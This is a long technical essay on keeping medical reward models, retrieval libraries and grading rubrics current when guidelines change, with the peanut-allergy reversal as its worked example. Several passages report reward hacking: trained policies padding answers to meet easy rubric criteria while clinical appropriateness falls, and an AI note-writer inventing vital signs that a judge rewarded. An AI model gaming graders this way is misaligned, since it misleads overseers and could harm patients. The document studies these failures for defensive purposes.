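ConflictMedQA, a benchmark Wu and colleagues published in November 2025, is the closest test of whether retrieval helps a model reject advice that conflicts with a current guideline. The figures here come from its first version, released as DriftMedQA.

The benchmark starts with 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025. For each one, Wu and colleagues wrote a conflicting version to stand in for outdated advice. Some versions changed which patients the advice applied to, a diagnostic threshold or how to deliver care. Others changed the strength of the wording or the treatment itself. A language model then turned each of the 390 recommendations, current and conflicting, into 11 clinical scenarios, for a total of 4,290. One of the 11 was neutral, and the others added a factor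 that might sway a decision, such as a patient's self-diagnosis or lack of money. The tested model had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario.

The seven models were GPT-4o, two Llama models, two Qwen models, Gemma-2-27B and Ministral-8B. None was good at both endorsing current advice and rejecting outdated advice. GPT-4o endorsed the current advice in 90% of scenarios but also endorsed the outdated advice in about 60%. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 72%. Ministral-8B endorsed only 20% of the outdated advice, but its overall accuracy was no higher than 60%, so it must also have rejected at least 60% of the current advice. GPT-4o had the highest overall accuracy, at 65%. A model that endorsed everything would have scored 50%.

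Wu and colleagues also measured how often a model contradicted itself by endorsing both versions in a pair, counting only pairs in which it endorsed at least one. Ministral-8B had the lowest rate of the seven models, at 34%. The average across models was highest for changes in how to deliver care (55%) and in the treatment itself (53%).

They then gave the models recommendations retrieved from a library of the 195 current ones. The search returned two for each scenario, and the right one was among them 92% of the time. Retrieval made every model they tried it on more likely to endorse current advice, but had mixed effects on whether models rejected outdated advice. Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B became worse at rejecting it. Llama-3-8B's rate of self-contradiction rose from 45% to 70%, even though the library contained no outdated text.

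The models may have treated a passage on the same subject as support for the advice without comparing the details. For example, "start at 4 to 6 months" and "wait until age three" are both about when to give a baby peanut. A judge that makes this mistake would approve both answers and produce a tie, so the policy would learn nothing. The team should therefore instruct the judge to check whether an answer contradicts the passage, and test the judge on answers that do.

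Preference tuning helped more consistently. Wu and colleagues used direct preference optimization to train three of the smaller models to prefer each current recommendation to its outdated version, until the models got every pair right. All three reached their best overall accuracy with both tuning and retrieval. Self-contradiction then fell to 10% for Ministral-8B and to 26% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 43% for Llama-3-8B after tuning alone.

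These results favor training a reward model to use a passage over just adding one to its input, but the evidence is limited. The tuning covered the same 195 recommendations as the test, so the results don't show how the models would handle a change they hadn't trained on. The outdated advice was also invented, and real superseded advice could be harder to reject because a model may have seen it in thousands of documents. Finally, the models judged advice in a scenario, which is close to a judge's task but not the same as scoring a policy's answers.

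### How often the search has to succeed

Whether retrieval is worth using depends on what the reward model would do without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it has the current text, 55% when it has a superseded one and 70% when it has none. If a search finds the current text with probability p and otherwise returns a superseded one, retrieval improves accuracy only if

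90p + 55(1 − p) > 70, or equivalently p > 15/35

The search therefore has to find the current text more than about 43% of the time. The general rule is

p > (accuracy with no text − accuracy with old text) / (accuracy with current text − accuracy with old text)

The 55% result reflects a real risk, since superseded articles also lowered every model's score in the Google study of BMJ guidance. A good date filter removes that risk because it returns nothing when it finds no current text, and the judge then scores without retrieved text, as it did for the 70% result.

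| Searches that find the current text | Accuracy if the rest return old text | Accuracy if the rest return nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 65.5% | 76% |
| 43% | 70% | 79% |
| 60% | 76% | 82% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 88% |

With the filter, retrieval helps at any success rate if the judge detects when it has no passage and irrelevant passages don't make its scores less accurate.

The break-even point also varies by subject. For a recent change that the judge hasn't learned, its accuracy without a text might be only 60%, and the search would have to succeed only 14% of the time. On the peanut reversal, the judge might already be right 88% of the time. The break-even point would then be 94%, and a search that succeeded less often would make the judge less accurate. A team should estimate these accuracies separately for recent changes, using its own test pairs.

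The system can pass the break-even point and still be unsafe, because failures can cluster here too. If the library has only the old edition of one guideline, every search on that subject fails in the same way.

### Old editions in the library

Similarity search ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the query. An old edition of a guideline and its replacement may differ by a single number, so both match a query almost equally well. *Contradictions in Context* tests this problem with questions taken from the headings of documents from Australia's medicines regulator. The study retrieved research abstracts from different years for each question. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made models' answers less consistent and less accurate, and the paper concludes that similarity alone isn't a reliable basis for medical retrieval.

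The library should keep the old edition for questions about the past, with an end date that excludes it from other searches. When a new edition arrives, the maintainer should add it and set the old one's end date in a single operation, so that no search can find both or neither.

Copies of old advice are harder to control. A hospital leaflet from 2005 might repeat the Academy's advice to wait until three without naming the source, and a website may show a recent date because somebody changed its layout. If the library includes such documents, closing the Academy's entry won't remove the advice from the library. The safest library for scoring contains only the governing texts in the register. Adding textbooks and articles would cover more questions, but each one would need its own date and a link to the recommendation it repeats.

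If a language model merges several search results into one block of evidence, as in Chen and colleagues' method, it might also mix editions of a guideline, such as by combining the old edition's age for starting peanut with the new edition's advice on testing. The filter has to run before the merge, because the merged passages no longer have their own dates.

### A judge that trusts its memory

Even with the right passage, the judge may rely on its own memory instead, as GPT-4o often did in Lee and colleagues' experiment with false reference answers. *Seeing through the Conflict* also describes the opposite problem, in which models rely too much on poor snippets. Its proposed remedy gives the model separate signals for whether a passage is on topic, whether it is factually consistent, and how confident the model is in its own memory.

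*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to rely more on its memory when retrieved text is wrong or misleading, while still using text that helps. This makes sense for a model that searches the open web. But the same training could lead a judge with a carefully maintained library to ignore a new guideline, because a guideline that contradicts what the judge has learned looks much like a misleading document. A team should decide whether it trusts the model's memory or the retrieved text more before choosing a method.

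The team can measure how far a reward model follows the passage by swapping the text. It scores the same two peanut answers twice, once with the 2017 addendum and once with the 2000 statement. Suppose early introduction leads by 0.6 points with the new text and trails by 2.6 with the old one. If the passage and the model's memory contribute separately to the score, then

effect of the passage = (0.6 − (−2.6)) / 2 = 1.6

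effect of memory = (0.6 + (−2.6)) / 2 = −1.0

What this model learned in training still favors waiting, but the passage has a larger effect. If the passage's effect were only 0.8, the model would score the outdated answer higher even with the current guideline in its input. A test that used only the new text would show that early introduction led by 0.6, but not how much of the old preference remained.

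Old preference pairs may help to correct this. In the earlier example, pooling the 900 old and 100 new peanut pairs made the reward model favor the old advice. If the team attaches the old guideline to the old pairs and the new guideline to the new ones, most of the labels are correct under the attached guideline, and the model has to use the guideline to fit both sets. Son and colleagues found that adding only the time period to each question made little difference. A guideline passage should give the model more to learn from because it contains the advice itself, but the team would need to confirm this with the swap test.

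Some recommendations are precise enough to check without a judge. *Beyond Outcome Verification* describes a reward in which a program checks each reasoning step against fixed rules, and applies it to assessing the risk of bias in medical studies, where guidelines define the criteria and the order of decisions. The resulting models scored up to 20% higher on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, than the best existing models, and 6.5% higher than models rewarded only for the final label. A program applies only the rules it contains, whereas a reward model may also draw on older guidelines from its training. A program could check whether an answer uses the 7.5% risk threshold for blood pressure medication, but not whether the answer explains the choice well to a worried patient.

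### Long guidelines with several branches

A guideline often gives different advice for different patients, so a search can find the current edition but return advice meant for other patients. If the retrieved passage on peanut stops before the exception for infants with a large skin reaction, the reward model could favor advice to start peanut at home for a baby who might have a serious reaction.

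Cancer guidelines are much more complicated. *MedGUIDE* tests whether models can follow a decision tree to the right decision, using clinical scenarios based on 55 trees from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network that cover 17 types of cancer. A judge has to do the same before it can score an answer, and the relevant branch may depend on several test results.

The whole document doesn't always fit in the judge's input. Med-PRM leaves room for 3,072 tokens of retrieved text (roughly 2,300 words) and cuts off the rest. Newer models can read far more, but the judge would still have to find the right branch of the guideline among many similar ones.

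It's better to divide the guideline by recommendation than by length. Each entry in the library should contain the advice, the patients it applies to, the exceptions and any definitions it relies on, even if these come from different pages. The query has to include the patient details that determine which recommendation applies. If the question doesn't mention whether the baby has had a skin test, the search should return the recommendations for both cases, and the reward model should favor an answer that asks about the test or explains why the result matters.

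### When the library changes during training

A new passage takes effect with the next score, which is a problem during a training run. The same answer can earn a high reward before the change and a low one after it, so the average reward may suddenly drop although the policy hasn't changed. Changing the passage partway through scoring a group of answers would be worse, because the training algorithm would compare scores based on two different standards.

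A late correction may also have little effect. Suppose the policy has already learned to give the old advice 98% of the time when the new edition arrives. The chance that all eight answers in a group give the old advice is then 0.98^8, or about 85%. If those answers are otherwise equally good, they all get the same low score and the policy learns nothing from them. If the policy gave the old advice only half the time, the chance would be 0.4%.

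The simplest precaution is to freeze a dated copy of the library for each run. Mei and colleagues used a fixed snapshot of documents for both training and evaluation, which also made their comparisons between models fair. Their instructions to the searching model included the current time and warned about outdated information, but the model still couldn't retrieve a document that wasn't in the snapshot. A team that uses a snapshot therefore has to check for changes just before taking it.

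For most changes, the team can wait until the next run to use the new edition. If a safety alert arrives midway through a run, the team should pause the run and find the affected questions in the log. It can then resume from a saved copy of the policy that predates most of the training on those questions, using the corrected library. If no such copy exists, the team can add examples of the current advice to the affected groups, so that training compares the policy's old answers with better ones.

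## Scoring against dated rubrics

A judge that receives a guideline passage still has to work out what the passage means for the answer it is scoring. Professionals can do that work in advance by writing a rubric with criteria such as "advises starting peanut foods at about 4 to 6 months". These criteria are easy to read and replace, but an ordinary rubric doesn't record when each one applies. A versioned rubric includes those dates. When a guideline changes, the maintainer keeps the old criterion, gives it an end date, and adds a new one.

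### The record for one criterion

Each version of a criterion has its own record, linked to the register entry for the recommendation it is based on. A criterion that a language model wrote from search results needs the same record as one that a doctor wrote. The table shows the three periods of US peanut advice in this form, with invented points and roles. To save space, it combines each period's criteria in one column.

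| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earns points | Advises keeping peanut out of the diet until age three (+7) | Says there is no good evidence that waiting prevents allergy (+7) | Advises starting peanut foods at about 4 to 6 months (+5); suggests asking about testing first (+2) |
| Loses points | Advises giving peanut in the first year (−8) | States that waiting, or starting early, prevents peanut allergy (−8) | Advises waiting until age one or later, without a test result or specialist's advice as the reason (−8) |
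| Source | Academy statement | Academy report | Expert panel addendum |
| Certainty rating | None on file | None on file | GRADE rating, copied from the addendum |
| Population | Infants with two allergic parents, or an allergic parent and sibling | Infants with one allergic parent or sibling | Infants with severe eczema, egg allergy or both |
| Jurisdiction | United States | United States | United States |
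| Start date | 2000 | January 2008 | January 2017 |
| End date | January 2008 | January 2017 | None |
| Reason for change | First version | Academy withdrew the advice to wait | Panel recommended an early start after the LEAP trial |
| Approver | Pediatric lead | Pediatric lead | Pediatric lead |

All three versions of the rubric also give 3 points for warning against whole nuts. That criterion is about choking, so changes in allergy advice don't affect it and it has no end date.

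The end dates depend on the team's rule for choosing among authorities. The Academy didn't replace its 2008 report until 2019, but version 2 ends in January 2017 because the team follows the expert panel from then on. A team that followed only the Academy would have kept version 2 for two more years. If each version applies from its start date up to, but not including, its end date, a program can check that exactly one version covers each day.

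Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language test for medical AI, comes closest to this design. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe its 6,411 criteria in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Each criterion that makes a medical claim links to a particular version of a source document and to the relevant words in it. The record also covers the population, the region, any threshold and the certainty of the evidence, but the fields they list don't include an end date, a reason for change or an approver. They point out that a team could use the links to find and recheck the criteria that a guideline revision affects, though they haven't yet tried this across successive editions.

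Their results also suggest recording a criterion's source separately from its text. In one part of the test, some criteria required an answer to state the relevant rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline, although the prompts hadn't asked for sources. Ten models averaged 0.165 out of 1 on these criteria and 0.366 on applying the rule to the patient. A model could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose points. A reward built this way would train the policy to cite documents, which is worth doing only if users need the citations.

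### One answer under three versions

The baby in the peanut test has severe eczema and two allergic parents, so she belongs to the population for all three versions. The answer that follows the 2017 advice tells her parents to start peanut foods now, ask the doctor about testing before the first taste, and avoid whole nuts. Under the rubric formula, it scores:

2000 version: (3 − 8) / 10 = −0.5, clipped to 0

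2008 version: 3 / 10 = 0.3

2017 version: (5 + 2 + 3) / 10 = 1

The matching answer, which says to wait until age three, scores 1, 0.3 and 0. The tie under the 2008 version is intentional, because the Academy had withdrawn its old advice without recommending the opposite. Under that version, an answer would have scored 1 if it warned against whole nuts and explained that waiting had no proven benefit.

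### Questions about past care

Suppose a parent asks whether a pediatrician was careless in 2004 to advise waiting until three. The rubric should use the date of the care, not the date of the question:

start date ≤ date of care < end date

This selects version 1, but its criteria don't fit the question. They reward an answer for telling a parent to keep peanut out of a baby's diet, and penalize one that adds, correctly, that babies today should start early. Each recommendation therefore needs a second set of criteria for questions about the past. A program can fill in most of the wording from the record, such as "states that in 2004 the Academy advised that high-risk infants not eat peanut until age three". Other criteria could give credit for saying that the advice has since changed, and deduct points for judging the pediatrician by the 2017 advice.

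The population field matters here too. The advice to wait until age three applied only to high-risk babies, and the Academy's 2000 definition didn't count a baby as high-risk if one parent had allergies and nobody else in the family did.

Dated records help because they show when advice changed, so the judge doesn't have to recall it. Even GPT-5 rarely identified the right year in Guan and colleagues' test. A language model still has to extract the date of care from the question. If the question gives no date, the rubric can give credit for requesting one.

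Zhao and colleagues are stricter about old editions. They use the latest valid version of a source, and accept an earlier one only if there is a good reason to use it and the differences don't alter the criterion. This rule suits a test of current knowledge, but a question about past care needs the earlier version because it differs from the latest one.

### Tying rewards to guidelines

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) give the fullest proposal for using dated standards as rewards. They criticize HealthBench for relying on physicians' opinions instead of the strongest clinical evidence. In their view, this could build regional biases and individual doctors' habits into the standard, and automated grading could add more biases. They expect the problem to be worst in poorer countries, because local guidelines may differ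 there and HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench doesn't formally link its criteria to the medical evidence or give a clear reason for each criterion's point value. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that HealthBench doesn't cover guidelines specific to China.

There is also a good case for relying on physicians. According to *Medmarks* (2026), physicians from 26 specialties wrote HealthBench, and one part of it uses 34 criteria that several physicians validated. Physicians can write criteria for questions that no guideline answers, and they know what patients misunderstand.

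The best evidence on their side is a check of HealthBench Professional, the related set based on clinicians' conversations. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) compares its 1,135 criteria with authoritative guidelines. After setting aside 150 criteria on matters such as formatting, it reports:

| Result | Criteria | Share of the 985 clinical criteria |
| --- | --- | --- |
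| A guideline passage supports the criterion | 881 | 89% |
| The guideline doesn't cover it | 67 | 7% |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 | 3% |
| The guideline says the evidence is lacking or experts disagree | 9 | 1% |

A language model did most of the matching, and the paper allows for an error rate of up to 3%, about as large as the share of contradictions. A supporting passage is also useful only if it comes from the current edition. Still, the physicians' opinions mostly agreed with the guidelines, so the lack of dates may be a bigger problem than the reliance on opinion. *MDIA* (2026) mentions HealthBench Professional criteria that rest on a 2017 update about preventing heart infections and a 2004 analysis of tube feeding. Both may still be right, but without a record of these sources, a maintainer wouldn't know which criteria to recheck when newer sources appear.

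Mutisya and colleagues propose basing rewards on version-controlled guidelines, meaning guidelines with every edition saved. The plan has three main parts.

*Rubric-to-guideline links* connect each criterion to the recommendation behind it, as in the record above.

*Evidence-weighted scoring* makes the reward depend partly on the quality of the evidence. A simple version would multiply a criterion's points by 1 for high certainty and 0.5 for low. This could make the penalty too small for an answer that recommends giving honey to babies. Nobody would run a randomized trial of honey in infants, and other kinds of evidence normally start at "low" under GRADE. If the penalty fell from 8 points to 4, an answer that met every other criterion in a 10-point rubric would score 0.6 instead of 0.2. GRADE rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence, partly because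 strong advice can be sensible on weak evidence when the possible harm is severe. It would be safer to set the points by the harm an error could cause, and use the certainty rating to decide how firmly an answer should be worded.

*Contextual override* would set a criterion aside when it doesn't suit the circumstances. For instance, an answer for a family with no access to allergy testing might not lose points for omitting testing. The facts in the question should decide whether an override applies. If the answer could trigger one, the policy might learn to claim exceptional circumstances to avoid difficult criteria.

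Mutisya and colleagues present this as a roadmap and report no test of it. They also want to include feedback from patients' later outcomes, which would take longer to collect. Med Evidence Bench has tried the links, and *GAPS* generates criteria from guidelines using GRADE, but both test finished models. Neither shows how a policy trained on such rewards would respond when a guideline changes.

### Reward models that read the criterion

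A general-purpose language model can judge answers against any rubric, but a reward model can also be trained for the job. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one that receives a single criterion along with the question and the answer, so the score is r(question, answer, criterion) instead of r(question, answer). To update the standard, a maintainer can in principle change the criterion without retraining the model.

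The training data consisted of about 50,000 medical questions with answers from three language models. Another model wrote a rubric for each question, experts corrected samples of 500 at a time, and GPT-4.1 judged the answers against each criterion. The reward model learned from preference pairs with a separate label for every criterion, so one answer could be preferred for accuracy and the other for safety.

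The scores combine into a reward for the policy:

reward = points for accuracy and quality, up to a maximum M − λ × number of safety violations

The penalty λ is at least as large as M, so a single violation cancels everything else the answer earned.

Licensed physicians labeled 795 test cases. The reward model chose the better answer in 86.55% of them, compared with 76.42% for GPT-5 and 64.30% for Qwen3-8B, the model Geng and colleagues started from. Most of its advantage over GPT-5 was in safety, where it judged 87.39% of pairs correctly, compared with GPT-5's 77.39%. On medical accuracy and completeness, GPT-5 was slightly ahead, 92.06% to 90.26%. The researchers built the test with the same procedure as the training data, which may have favored their model.

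A policy trained with the reward model scored 53.64 on HealthBench, while policies trained with three other medical methods scored between 46.27 and 47.41. This is better evidence that the method helps in training, because HealthBench's criteria came from people who did not develop it.

These results don't show whether the model would follow a criterion that contradicts its training. If the training criteria nearly always agreed with accepted medicine, the model could do well by recognizing good medicine and paying little attention to the criterion. A new criterion that reversed the peanut advice might then have little effect. Geng and colleagues acknowledge a different problem, which is that their reliance on expert consensus limits the method where guidelines are ambiguous.

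Studies of other judges suggest that they don't reliably follow the reference or criterion they are given. Lee and colleagues' judges often rejected answers that matched a false reference. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether judges notice when the content a criterion requires is missing. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a language model delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases where it had done so before, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When only generic statements were deleted, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%, so credit depended only partly on the required content.

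A direct contradiction may be easier to detect than missing content, and a model trained one criterion at a time may do better than a general-purpose judge. A team can check this by repeating the swap test with the criteria from 2000 and 2017 in place of guideline passages. The test should also include a made-up criterion, such as "advises starting peanut at nine months". No edition behind the three records gives that advice, so a model that scores a nine-month answer highest under this criterion is probably using the criterion rather than a memorized guideline.

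If the model fails, the team can train it on pairs labeled under both versions, with the matching criterion attached to each label. But a model that follows any criterion will also follow one with a typo. If someone enters "4 to 6 months" as "46 months", the model will reward advice to wait almost four years, so the approver needs to read the exact text the model will receive.

### Editing for the standard or for the training run

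Some systems revise rubrics automatically to improve training, even when the professional standard hasn't changed. Fan and Yoon's system, MetaRubric, alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric. When a judge gives an answer credit for content it lacks, a language model proposes clearer wording. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so an answer can't earn credit just by noting that advice varies by region.

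During one training run on HealthBench, MetaRubric revised 4,727 of 10,448 criteria (45.2%) at least once. The average length of a criterion grew from 40.8 words to 46.3. The count includes changes to a label for how a requirement depends on the facts of the case, so the wording of some of these criteria may not have changed. It also doesn't measure how many criteria were medically wrong, because every revision had to preserve the original requirement. MetaRubric accepted a revision only if it brought the judge closer to a reference panel of stronger models and passed a separate check of its meaning.

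That rule prevents the rubric from drifting toward whatever the policy already does, but it would also preserve outdated advice. For example, MetaRubric could make the criterion "advises waiting until age three" clearer and harder to exploit, and so train the policy to give the old advice more reliably.

The final rubric is not a better general standard. Training with MetaRubric, which revises the rubric as training proceeds, raised a small Qwen model's score on the accuracy part of HealthBench's hard questions from 8.83 to 13.02. A copy trained with the final rubric from the start scored only 9.04. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions helped because they matched the model's errors at each stage. Each result comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

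*AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a longer history. It stores an analysis of each answer it examines, a summary of each training step, and a record of every rubric edit. Before the next edit, it retrieves recent summaries and older records of similar problems. It can then correct a behavior that earns undeserved points, raise a requirement the policy has mastered, or leave the rubric as it is. The best version scored 36.0 on HealthBench, and the strongest alternative scored 33.0.

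The history helps AMARIS avoid repeating an edit that failed, but it contains evidence about the policy, not about medicine. If every answer already recommends introducing peanut early, the criterion for that advice no longer separates good answers from bad ones, and AMARIS could delete it. Deleting it would have little effect at first, but if the policy later returned to the old advice, the rubric would have no criterion to penalize it.

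Automatic edits need a rule about evidence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) used one in a study of AI-written notes on doctors' appointments. A judge scored the notes for completeness and rewarded those that listed vital signs, even if the AI had invented them. In one recorded visit, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the AI's note gave a blood pressure of 120/80 and a pulse of 72. The judge gave it full marks.

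The researchers used a language model as an editor to rewrite the rubric. They gave it eight notes, with scores from the judge and from a stronger model that stood in for a physician. Every substantive edit had to cite a disagreement between those scores that the notes supported. The editor could generalize from an example, but it couldn't base a change only on its prior knowledge. If it found no supported disagreement, it had to return the rubric unchanged.

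How well the rule worked depended on the sample of notes. Before training, 1.6% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs. When the eight notes in the sample came from the untrained model, which rarely invented vital signs, training on the revised rubric raised this share to 19.8%. When they came from a model already trained on the flawed judge, with extra weight on its less likely outputs, the share fell to 1.0%. With three runs per condition, the 19.8% is imprecise (95% interval 4.7% to 42.2%), but the direction makes sense because an editor can't cite an error that its sample doesn't contain.

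A change in a professional standard calls for different evidence. An editor that remembers the 2017 peanut advice shouldn't change the criterion from memory, because it might misremember the advice or recall an edition that is no longer in force. It needs the guideline's text. The record's "reason for change" field can separate the kinds of edit:

| Reason for the edit | Evidence to cite | What may change |
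| --- | --- | --- |
| The standard changed | The relevant passages in the old and new editions | The requirement, its points and its dates |
| Judges misread the criterion | Answers that a judge scored wrongly | The wording, but not the requirement |
| Training needs a different emphasis | The policy's recent results | The points, within limits the approver sets |

Without this separation, a maintainer reviewing a few months of automatic edits could find thousands of changes, of which only a handful are real reversals.

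### When easy criteria outweigh a reversal

A rubric can contain the right criterion and still reward the wrong answer, because under the usual formula an answer can make up for one serious mistake by meeting many easy criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how damaging this can be. Its main experiment trained a small Qwen model on medical rubrics, then scored it on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" is the score on each conversation's own criteria. "Appropriateness" is the score on physicians' consensus criteria that the training didn't use, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

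Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" was more than 10,000 characters long and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. A language model did the scoring, but two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers, one in about two thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all.

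The paper also measures the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a specific medical item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Removing the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as an ordinary paraphrase changed it. Making the trained model's answers 42% shorter left appropriateness about the same, so length wasn't the main cause.

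The proposed remedy is to put related criteria in groups. A group earns its points only if an answer meets every criterion in it and avoids every fault:

score = points for groups fully met / points for all groups

Each group also has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with this method scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage. Both scores were better than with ordinary rubric training, but appropriateness was still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

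Points from one group can still offset points lost in another. For example, a team might add 20 easy criteria worth 2 points each to the 2017 peanut rubric, such as "describes the signs of an allergic reaction". A long answer says to wait until age three, doesn't mention testing, warns against whole nuts and meets all 20 easy criteria. A short answer gives the current advice in full and meets 10 of them. In the grouped score, the four peanut criteria form one group worth 18 points, with the 8-point penalty counted as a requirement to avoid the old advice. The easy criteria form four groups of five, and the short answer completes two of these groups.

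| How the points combine | Long answer with the old advice | Short answer with the current advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sum | (3 + 40 − 8) / 50 = 0.70 | (10 + 20) / 50 = 0.60 |
| Groups | 40 / 58 = 0.69 | (18 + 20) / 58 = 0.66 |
| Ordinary sum, but the old advice means a score of 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

Grouping narrows the gap, but only the last rule gives the current advice the higher score. ProMedical's penalty for safety violations works similarly, and Med Evidence Bench gives no points to an answer with a safety-critical error.

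A rule this strict makes other mistakes more serious. If nobody updates it after the next reversal, every correct answer will score 0. A judge could also apply it to an answer that mentions the old advice only to say that it is out of date. In Geng and colleagues' safety test, about 8.5% of the violations their model flagged weren't real. I would reserve the rule for superseded advice that could seriously harm someone, and have a professional check a sample of the answers it rejects. An answer that misses a change from "should take" to "may consider" needs only to lose points.

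### Judgment and upkeep

A list of criteria can't anticipate everything that matters in an answer. The peanut rubric gives full marks to an answer that recommends starting today, even if the parent has mentioned that the baby is ill. Adding a criterion for illness would fix that case but leave other gaps. Having the judge read the whole answer against the entire list and give one overall score may partly solve this. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, this recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness without changing the criteria. However, an overall score makes it harder to tell which criterion caused a low mark.

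Even professionals disagree about how a guideline applies to a patient. When three senior physicians graded the same answers for Zhao and colleagues, they agreed least on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Exact dates and sources would not have removed that disagreement. For close cases, a team could have two professionals grade the answer and record their reasons when they differ.

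Keeping HealthBench's 48,000 criteria up to date could take about 550 hours in the first year, or 14 weeks of full-time work. This estimate assumes that 87% of the criteria are clinical, as in HealthBench Professional, that they become outdated at the 8% first-year rate in the Spanish guidelines, and that each of the roughly 3,300 affected criteria takes ten minutes to review. The true figure could be much lower, because many changes would leave the advice the same, and a professional can review all the criteria that rest on one recommendation together.

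When a team can't keep up with reviews, an overdue criterion should stay in force and go to the top of the reviewer's list, unless there is specific evidence that it is wrong. Letting unreviewed criteria expire automatically would be dangerous because some old advice is still correct. If the honey warning expired because the reviewer was busy, the policy could earn full marks for recommending honey to a six-month-old.

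## Releasing the update and retraining the systems that depend on it

Correcting a reward model doesn't change a policy that has already been trained with it. The policy answers from its own weights, which still reflect the old scores. If it tells parents 95% of the time to wait until age three, it will keep doing so until the team changes the policy too.

The team should first list everything that depends on the old reward model's scores. Besides the main policy, this may include other teams' policies, smaller models trained to imitate the main policy, and collections of "good" answers that the old reward model selected. A new policy trained on such a collection can learn the old advice even if its own reward model is correct.

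### Three ways to carry the correction through

| Method | Takes effect | Lasts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give the policy an instruction or the current guideline text | Within a day | As long as the text stays in the input | The policy may not follow it |
| Have the new reward model choose the best of several answers | Within days | As long as the selection step runs | At least one answer must give the current advice |
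| Train the policy further with the new reward model | After the next training run, often weeks later | Until later training disturbs it or the standard changes again | Slow and expensive, and may affect other answers |

These times are rough estimates. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, also describe changing a model's weights as the slowest kind of correction, and argue for correcting a model while it runs as well as retraining it. They mention a Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable in 2024 because its chatbot had misstated the airline's bereavement fare policy. A team that waits for the next training run may be responsible for the wrong answers its system gives in the meantime.

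A temporary instruction could give the policy the 2017 peanut recommendation. This should help, but models in the Google study of BMJ guidance didn't always fully follow the current article even when it was in the prompt. As instructions accumulate, old ones can also contradict newer guidelines, so each instruction needs an owner and a review date in the register.

To choose the best of several answers, the policy writes n answers and the user sees the one the corrected reward model scores highest. If the policy gives the current advice with probability p, the chance that at least one answer contains it is

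1 − (1 − p)^n

At a p of 5%, eight answers give a 34% chance, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. Writing 59 answers to every question would be far too expensive for most services. But if a temporary instruction raises p to 50%, five answers give a 97% chance, so the two quick methods work well together.

Further training is the most durable method, but its effects aren't permanent. Amo Alonso and Pavone note that behavior learned through human feedback can be fragile when the weights change slightly. Later training on an unrelated subject could therefore bring back the old peanut advice, so every future release should include the peanut test. Before removing the temporary instruction, the team should also test the retrained policy without it, because the instruction could hide a failed correction.

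### When the reference model learned the old advice

Further training can fail even with a correct reward model, because of the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model. The usual objective, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it, is to maximize the average of

r(question, answer) − β × KL(policy, reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, which is often the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit errors in the reward model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that it also reduces the risk that the policy forgets what the base model knew.

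The best solution is to multiply the reference model's odds by exp(gap / β), as in the earlier example with two guidelines. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses this solution.

Suppose the original model gave the old and new peanut advice equally often, and the team trained it with β set to 1, using the outdated reward model, which scored the old advice 2.9 points higher. The resulting policy would give the old advice 95% of the time.

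The team then corrects the reward model, so that the new advice leads by 2.9 points, and trains again. If it uses the current policy as the reference, the best solution is

odds of the new advice = (1/19) × exp(2.9) ≈ (1/19) × 19 = 1

The retrained policy gives the new advice only half the time. The reference policy already reflects the old scores, so the second run effectively adds the new scores to the old ones, and they cancel. This happens at any value of β, provided both runs use the same value.

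Training stops at 50% new advice because of the penalty. Moving from 5% to 95% would raise the average score by 2.65 points, but the penalty would also be 2.65 points, so there would be no net gain. Moving from 5% to 50% raises the score by 1.32 points, with a penalty of only 0.83.

The table shows the best solution for several references, with the new advice leading by 2.9 points.

| How often the reference gives the new advice | After training with β = 1 | After training with β = 0.5 |
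| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |
| 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 16% | 78% |

The simplest remedy is to use a reference model from before the outdated training. In the example, this raises the new advice to 95% in one run. The team should give that model the peanut test first, since it may have learned the old advice from pretraining or example answers.

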